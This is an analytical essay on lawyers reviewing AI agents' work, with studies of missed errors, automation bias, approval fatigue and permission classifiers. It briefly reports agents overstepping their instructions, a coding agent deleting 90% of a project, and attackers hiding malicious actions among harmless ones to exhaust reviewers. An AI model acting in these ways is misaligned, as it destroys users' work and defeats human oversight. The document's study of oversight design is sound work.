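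Another remedy is to hold people responsible for choosing the tool. Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. The public approval requirement doesn't carry over to law firms, but they could still require the written justification and evidence. To gather that evidence, a firm could plant errors in closed cases and count how many its associates catch under a normal deadline. If they caught only a few, Green's argument would count against relying on their approvals, and perhaps against buying the product.

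SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) mentions a similar idea from a group at Harvard, who would classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls them. At the associate's firm, the technology committee had much of that control.

Insurance gives firms another reason to examine what they buy. The broker Lockton advises law firms on these risks. Its guidance doesn't set the terms of any policy, but it suggests what firms may have to show after a claim. Lockton's *Why Agentic AI is a core enterprise and governance risk* recommends documented human review before anyone relies on higher-risk work such as legal research or contract analysis, and an audit trail that covers the agent's prompts, sources, decisions and actions as well as the approvals. It also advises against letting an agent file a document, bind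 the firm, transfer money or write to outsiders without human authorisation.

Lockton also wants contracts with vendors to cover liability, audit rights, notice of incidents and the use of client data to train models. It advises firms to avoid products whose terms conflict with their professional obligations. A firm that followed this advice would at least have questioned the contract in the example, and might have asked for notice whenever a court dropped out of the database. Large firms can ask for such changes, but a firm of three lawyers will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms or find another product.

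The audit trail could protect the associate or hurt her. Tombs sees a good trail as the way out of the crumple zone, because a lawyer could then defend herself by showing that the process and controls were reasonable, without claiming to have known every intermediate step. That works if the trail includes the product's settings, the courts it covered and the time the associate had. If it contains only her forty approvals, the firm can use the same record to satisfy its insurer's demand for documented review and to blame her.

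Making firms liable to regulators as well as to clients would bring responsibility closer to the people who choose tools and set workloads. The SRA's code for firms already does this in England and Wales. New York and New Jersey also allow law firms to be disciplined, unlike most American states. A firm could still respond to a fine by dismissing the associate who reviewed the work, so this remedy doesn't guarantee that the people in control will bear the blame.

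Lawyers could also refuse tools they can't check. The Law Society says it knows of no existing or planned duty on solicitors to use AI in legal services (Rose, 2026, *Law Society: You may sometimes need client consent to use AI*). But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce said in July that professionals could be sued for negligence for failing to use it. The Law Society replied that this would depend on whether a comparable reasonable professional should have used AI in that situation. For now, a solicitor who refuses a research agent because the vendor won't list the courts it covers has a much better defence than one who refuses only because they dislike AI.

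This right belongs mainly to the firm. An associate can't refuse the firm's chosen product unless a partner lets her, and the partner may have promised the client a lower bill. Rose reports that, under the Law Society's practice note, firms billing by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing and verifying AI output if that is consistent with their client agreement. Those firms therefore have one less excuse for hurrying her. But with a fixed fee, every extra hour of checking reduces the firm's profit.

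### One person to hold to account

Defenders of the lawyer's duty can accept most of this and still deny that it justifies weakening the duty. The client in the example didn't choose the agent, has no contract with the vendor, and can't tell whether the model, the database, the settings or the associate failed. If responsibility were divided according to control, the client might have to pursue several parties, each of which could blame the others. A duty that the lawyer can't delegate avoids this. As the SRA puts it, using AI "does not transfer responsibility". Once the firm has compensated the client, it can pursue the vendor with the help of the contract, the log and an insurer.

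Treating the agent as the decision maker might also be dangerous. In a September 2026 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, 72% of a panel of AI experts agreed that governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, said the term "autonomous decision maker" enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles replies that naming a single human owner can also launder blame, by moving it onto the nearest employee. Elish still considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice.

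The duty also affects which tools lawyers buy. Because a lawyer can't pass her liability to the vendor, she ought to ask what a product leaves out before using it, and refuse it if she gets no answer. Gellis (2026) argues in *Not Ready For Prime Time* that vendors who want to sell to lawyers will have to design tools that lawyers can use without breaking their ethical rules, and that nobody can yet presume AI tools meet this standard. If enough firms turned down products for this reason, vendors would have to disclose more, and later reviewers could do their job better.

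This is a strong reply on behalf of the client, who should be able to recover from the firm no matter which supplier made the mistake. It also works well when the lawyer practises alone. She chose the tool, accepted its terms and decided how many matters to take on, so if she approves forty steps without reading them, she has little basis for complaining that someone else designed the process. She would still have a fair complaint if the vendor had concealed the missing court.

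The critics' case is stronger inside a large firm, and between the firm and its vendor. There, the people who chose the product and set the deadline may be able to defend their own decisions by pointing to the associate's approvals. Her duty gives her a reason to refuse the tool, but she has no power to do so. The firm can owe the client full compensation without treating the associate as the main cause of the loss.

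The type of error also matters. If the motion had misquoted a case that was open on her screen, the associate would deserve much of the blame, even on a busy afternoon. She deserves less for the missing court because the product reported that the search was complete. How much less depends partly on whether a careful associate would have run a separate search anyway.

She could have helped herself by writing at step 12 that she hadn't checked which courts the database covered. The partner would then have known about the gap before he signed, and leaving it unchecked would have been his decision as well as hers. If the product offers only "approve" and "reject", she has nowhere to write this except in an email.

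## Do people catch an agent's errors when they review its steps?

The associate who approved forty steps in two hours missed the step that lost the motion. Green would expect that result, while the case for the glass box depends on lawyers usually doing better. No published experiment appears to have tested lawyers approving an agent's steps. *From Process to Evidence* (July 2026), a survey of empirical research on legal AI, covers studies of errors in general-purpose models and commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between human and AI answers, and how accurately AI models verify citations. None of these studies measures what lawyers notice when they approve an agent's steps.

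The closest evidence comes from studies of people who reviewed the work of agents that book trips, write code or search the web, and of doctors who received wrong advice from a chatbot. Two of the experiments counted missed errors. Reviewers missed 46% of the errors in one and 61% in the other, often with high confidence.

### Approving the plan and each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes the experiment most like the glass box. In it, 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card debt, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment.

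One group of participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. A second had to approve, correct or replace each action. A third did both, and a fourth left everything to the agent. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with the right result.

| | Agent acts alone | User approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan stands** | 54% | 53% |
| **User can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

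The group that did the most reviewing had the best results, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Inattentive reviewing does not explain this, because 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans did so at least once, and 114 of the 124 who reviewed actions changed at least one.

Their changes helped with some tasks and hurt others. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. Approving each action raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, so most reviewers still ended up with a wrong result. In a currency task, one step of the plan contained two transactions, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Everyone who had to accept that plan failed, even those who then approved each action. Among people who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% succeeded. This supports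 NexLaw's argument for checking early, though few people used the opportunity well.

Reviewers also introduced errors into correct work. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time when it acted alone. When people could edit the plan before the agent acted, the success rate fell to 75%. People who argue for approval gates rarely consider this risk, which a law firm would face whenever a hurried reviewer wrongly changed a sound search.

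He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and compared their answers with the plan's quality. Participants were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. At least 90% of those who couldn't edit the flawed television repair plan trusted it. Reviewing both the plan and the actions increased people's mental workload.

The experiment probably understates how well a lawyer could catch an agent's errors. Participants were members of the public who earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, and some of the flaws broke formatting rules that they had just learned. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current agent would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to see.

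### Errors that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote a function directly into a file, and the participant could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent about it. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before the participant could hand it over, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

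Each participant had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the checks in two, and contained a silent defect in two, meaning an error that produces no warning and passes the routine checks. In one task, for example, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants reviewed finished code, so each task resembles a single large approval gate more than a series of small ones.

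Each participant encountered one silent defect in each of two rounds. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or not. A partner would therefore learn little by asking an associate whether she is sure.

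Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code after they found the problem, so the figures don't show that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes. Successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and that time would look idle in a log of clicks.

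Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each review broke down.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone did some checking, but many of the checks could not have revealed the error. People reran the task's example or asked the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would also have passed despite the error. Entering a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have revealed it immediately.

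Even if the associate had had time to open all fourteen cases in step 12, she could have made the same kind of mistake. Searching for anything the missing court had decided since January would have been a better-targeted check. That search would have returned nothing, which should have made her suspicious.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, they suggest that a firm should give the review to someone who knows limitation law rather than to whoever is most comfortable with the software.

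A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the evidence as suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

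People fixed 39% of the defects overall, but that rate can't serve as an estimate for legal work because the researchers chose the defects and the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants also said they would have tried harder if more had been at stake.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

The missing court was hard to spot partly because searching appellate decisions was the right step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Magentic-UI lets users edit its plan, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and shows a trace, a record of its plans and actions with screenshots and stated reasons. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience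 of agents.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

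In the second study, people judged answers that the agent had already produced, using one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

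Many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A reasonable process supports the answer only if the agent carried it out properly. Anyone can see that comparing the cost of tickets for four visits with the price of a pass is the right method, without knowing that one of the prices is a guess. A summary of the main steps makes such an error harder to catch because it shows the method and leaves out the detail that contains the mistake.

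Participants also compared the agent's path with the one they would have taken themselves. This worked when the agent had left out a step. One person, for example, noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the question required. But the comparison gives false reassurance when the agent takes the expected step and does it badly. A lawyer who reads "State appellate decisions searched" is reassured in the same way, because she would have searched them too. The comparison also keeps people's attention on the sources that the agent chose. One participant said, "We can only validate by the path they go through".

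Some participants felt lost when they saw requirements without the steps that led to them, so for the third study Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

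The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the display by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, so requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks. With only twelve participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance. But a firm that chose between two products by asking which one made its associates feel surer could easily pick the wrong one.

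### Doctors, judges and wrong advice

Psychologists and engineers have studied this kind of deference for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, or to overlook a problem the system didn't flag, such as the missing court. People may miss signs of an error or believe the system's judgment is better than their own, and a general preference for mental shortcuts makes both more likely.

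Relying on a system that is usually right is sensible, and nobody can recheck everything. This reliance becomes a bias if it is just as strong when the system is wrong. Experimenters can measure the bias by planting errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Half received correct recommendations, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

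Doctors who received correct advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group that received errors. The course did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. However, some of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

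*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that allows a more direct comparison. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. As with the programmers, knowledge of the subject reduced errors but did not eliminate them. A 30% error rate in the suggestions would be high for a product in clinical use, and the review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

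By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, finds no sign that judges over-rely on software that predicts a defendant's risk. The first field trial of such a tool, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on its main outcomes. The authors think this should ease fears of automation bias, but they say the research is in its infancy.

The evidence on judges and risk scores is the best evidence against assuming that lawyers will defer to a machine. But a judge can read the file, hear from both sides and give the score no weight, while a lawyer approving an agent's research has to evaluate the research itself. If she ignores it and does her own, she is no longer using the agent.

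In a much larger experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with specific training, the assistant with only general training, or no assistant. Districts where more judges had the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The experiment did not test for missed errors, and appeals are a limited measure of accuracy because someone has to notice a mistake before appealing against it. The training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and towards tasks such as improving text. A law firm could similarly give agents the work that its lawyers can most easily check.

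Participants in many of these experiments might have been more careful if the cases had been real, but Colin Holbrook, who co-wrote an experiment in which people received AI advice about simulated drone strikes, doubts that indifference explains such results. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, he said that "these people were really trying" and that they would have killed many innocent people in a real operation.

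### Designs that have helped

Requiring reviewers to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's output may help them catch its errors. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), members of the public read witness statements and judged how likely it was that a defendant was guilty. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain did this with support from a supposed AI system that was always wrong. Those who saw its assessment first judged guilt less accurately than those who gave their own view first.

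Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then click a button to validate or modify it, much as a lawyer would choose between "approve" and "reject". They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. That alone doesn't prove they defer too much, since most of the assessments could be right. But an official can validate an assessment without forming her own view, and if she does form one, the assessment may anchor it.

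A legal agent could use the same idea at the research gate. Before showing its results, it would ask the lawyer which courts' decisions bind the judge, then show her list beside a list of the courts it had searched. This would take her a minute or two and would expose a court that the agent had left out. It would expose a gap in the database only if the agent's list also gave the date of the latest decision the database held from each court.

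People who form their own view can still abandon it after seeing the AI's. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial at the University of Minnesota in which about 100 law students used AI either from the outset or only as a final editor. Students who began with stronger analyses sometimes made them worse by adopting the AI's revisions, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Forming a view also takes time. A lawyer who worked out her own answer at all forty steps would be doing the research herself, so a firm would have to reserve this method for a few gates.

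The evidence for listing requirements and assumptions is weaker. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies liked the assumptions, and a few used them to find errors, but the final display did not help people reject more wrong answers. An agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. It might report that it assumed Illinois law applies, but probably not that it assumed its database is up to date. The vendor would have to supply information about how current the database is from its own records.

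Targeted tests are more clearly associated with success. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they examined a specific risk, and in only 2 of the other 31. But participants chose how to test, and those who knew what to test may have been better programmers. The researchers suggest that software should make clear what a passed check does and does not establish, and show which requirements remain untested, but they have not yet tried this. Legal software, for example, could replace "citations checked" with "all 14 cases exist; no check for later decisions".

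The strongest evidence for a particular design comes from another randomised trial with doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

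The ratings were averaged from three language models from different families. This automated checker improved human review by showing doctors where to look. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The lights also work only if the other models don't tend to miss the same errors as the first. If they do, a green light might make a lawyer look less closely than she would have without it.

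Feedback may help too. Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender* reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people overrode wrong AI answers 20% of the time. When the researchers rewarded good performance and told participants immediately whether each answer was right, the rate rose to 42%. The programmers also saw their results after the first round. In the second, they recognised 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%, though they were no more likely to run extra checks. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of that improvement.

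Lawyers seldom get such quick feedback. An opponent may point out a missed decision months later, or nobody may ever notice it. A firm could test its associates by planting errors in closed cases and tell them right away what they missed, but this would prepare them only for the kinds of error the firm thought to plant.

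## Does careful review survive volume and habit?

Most participants in those experiments made fewer than twenty decisions. A lawyer who works with an agent every day could approve that many steps in a morning and face similar requests the next day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval. Most of the evidence on it comes from programmers, who began using agents that request permission to run commands before lawyers began using agents to draft motions.

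### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

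Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove vigilance either, because the user may prefer another approach. Still, the contrast between commands and plans suggests that people engage more with a plan, which comes up less often and describes their goal in ordinary language. That favours the first gate in NexLaw's example, where the lawyer reads a four-line plan, over a gate after every search.

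Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%.

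Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue would also account for only part of the problem, because about five in six testers who saw the command early failed to block it.

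Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the test while making the classifier the default for most of its plans, and it sells a product that is more useful when it can run for hours without stopping. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a lawyer who signs a motion.

In an earlier post, Anthropic was more cautious about the classifier. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, mostly because it mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. The test therefore shows that software can spot dangerous commands better than an inattentive reviewer, but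 it doesn't show that software can do better than a careful one.

### Trust or habit?

Long experience with an agent might make people careless, or it might teach them where to look. Anthropic's study of real use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is compatible with both. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

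Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

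An interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering. The study doesn't show how many errors either group missed, so we can't tell from it whether experienced users were supervising better or just less.

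*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of declining care in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The same projects' approval rate for code written by people fell over a similar period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

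Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents were updated during the period, so their code may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. Approval in their study was also far below the 97% rate for Claude Code's prompts. A project maintainer reviewing a complete piece of work seems much more willing to withhold approval than someone who wants a command to finish.

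Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

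About three-quarters of them also looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This selective attention is a sensible way to spot actions that look dangerous, but it would have been little use at step 12 of the failed motion, where an incomplete search looked as routine as a complete one.

The volunteers described their own behavior and may have had stronger views than most people. The share who said they read carefully is much higher than the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command, but the two groups were different people doing different work, so the gap proves little.

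### Turning the prompts off

Some users get tired of approval requests and turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent asked but the prompt didn't show what the command would do (a few reports involved both). One user switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

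People post about disasters more often than about uneventful sessions, so these reports can't show how risky automatic approval is. They do show how too many approval requests can lead people to turn them off and miss the one that mattered. A law firm could prevent its staff from turning the requests off, but those who would have done so might then click "approve" without reading.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that requires approval less often. It holds the agent's changes provisionally until the user accepts or discards them as a batch, and it requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. A legal version might hold drafts, calendar changes and outgoing emails until the lawyer releases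 them. This would make mistakes easier to reverse, although the lawyer would still have to recognise them.

### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the cost of asking too often. A reviewer has a capacity, C, and catches every dangerous action until she has reviewed that many requests. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

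reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests reviewed − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software scored the actions for risk and sent her only the riskier 64%, 42% got through. Some dangerous actions then ran without any review, but she caught more of those she saw.

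The numbers come from a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that its result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. No one fitted the curve to real people, and the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect looks optimistic, given that testers caught about 17% early in a session. Still, the model illustrates how each harmless request uses some of the attention that a dangerous request will need later. An attacker could exploit this by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In a law firm, a badly designed agent could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

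Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people are more careful when they get fewer approval requests, which suggests that volume is not the whole problem. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

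| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model handles routine actions and refers the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. People in the third group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

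This suggests that advance limits may not replace case-by-case decisions, because users may postpone the decision and then approve the action with little scrutiny. But 18 actions are probably too few to tire anyone, and the job took only about two minutes. Some participants in the third group also joined after random assignment had ended. Rules that a law firm writes for all its matters may be firmer than those an individual writes in a few seconds. Still, the experiment suggests that fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions.

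### Fifty steps

Suppose a motion takes fifty steps, and each step independently has a 2% chance of containing an error. If a lawyer catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.02(1 − *c*))⁵⁰.

| Share of errors caught | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 58% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% |

A reviewer who performed like Anthropic's testers would barely reduce the chance of an error remaining in the motion. To bring that chance below 5%, she would have to catch about 95% of the errors. At three minutes a step, the review would take two and a half hours, more than the associate had for forty approvals. She would spend most of that time on correct steps, because the average motion would contain only one error.

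The formula treats every error as equally serious. Suppose that errors in only ten of the fifty steps could lose the motion. If the lawyer spent all her time on those ten, at fifteen minutes each, and caught 90% of the errors, the chance that a fatal one survived would be about 2%. If she spread her time evenly across all fifty and caught 13.6%, that chance would be 16%. Concentrating on a few steps is much better if she can tell which ones matter, but she may not be able to in a new area of law.

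Errors are also rarely independent. A database that lacks a court's decisions affects every search that depends on it. More motions might then be free of errors than the formula predicts, but a faulty one would tend to contain several. If the screen doesn't show that the decisions are missing, the lawyer will miss the error each time, so *c* is zero for that error however long she looks. A later step can sometimes expose an earlier mistake, which helps her. The formula also assumes that her attention stays constant and that she never spoils a correct step, although participants who edited sound plans did spoil correct steps.

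The 13.6% figure is not a sound forecast for a law firm. Anthropic's testers had to notice a plainly dangerous command, whereas the errors hardest for a lawyer to catch are statements that look right, so her catch rate could be lower. But it could also be higher, because she knows the client and can lose her licence. She might also approve a few substantial stages instead of hundreds of small commands, which would be closer to reviewing plans than permission prompts.

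Software is also easier to check. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a lawyer checking a legal argument may have to repeat much of the research. Anthropic suggests that this difficulty could slow the growth of trust in fields such as law. Lawyers might then stay suspicious for longer than programmers did, or they might give up careful checking sooner because each check takes more work. Only a study of lawyers at work could show which effect is stronger.

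### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence, considering alternatives and noticing when something is odd. The argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this an irony of automation. Operators still have to handle the rare and difficult cases, but they are badly out of practice because the routine ones have been automated.

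They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce more of them, even if nobody intends it to. Careful review then becomes still harder. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the user may only have been in a hurry.

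The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies done without the AI was 22.4%.

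Doctors in Poland may have lost some skill, but the before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, didn't fall significantly. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, which discusses a different study, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

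Novices may be at greater risk because they haven't yet acquired the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers, in which those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A law firm that has an agent write first drafts and trainees approve them could face this problem in a few years, when those trainees become supervisors.

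It is less clear how long such effects last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews experiments in which people worked with AI and then without it. In some, people were less persistent and performed worse immediately afterwards; another found no later decline. Most of these studies also looked at people who did a task with AI help, not people who approved an agent's work. The evidence therefore does not fully support the slogan. Approving every step might even preserve more skill than reading only the finished motion, if the lawyer thinks about each step.

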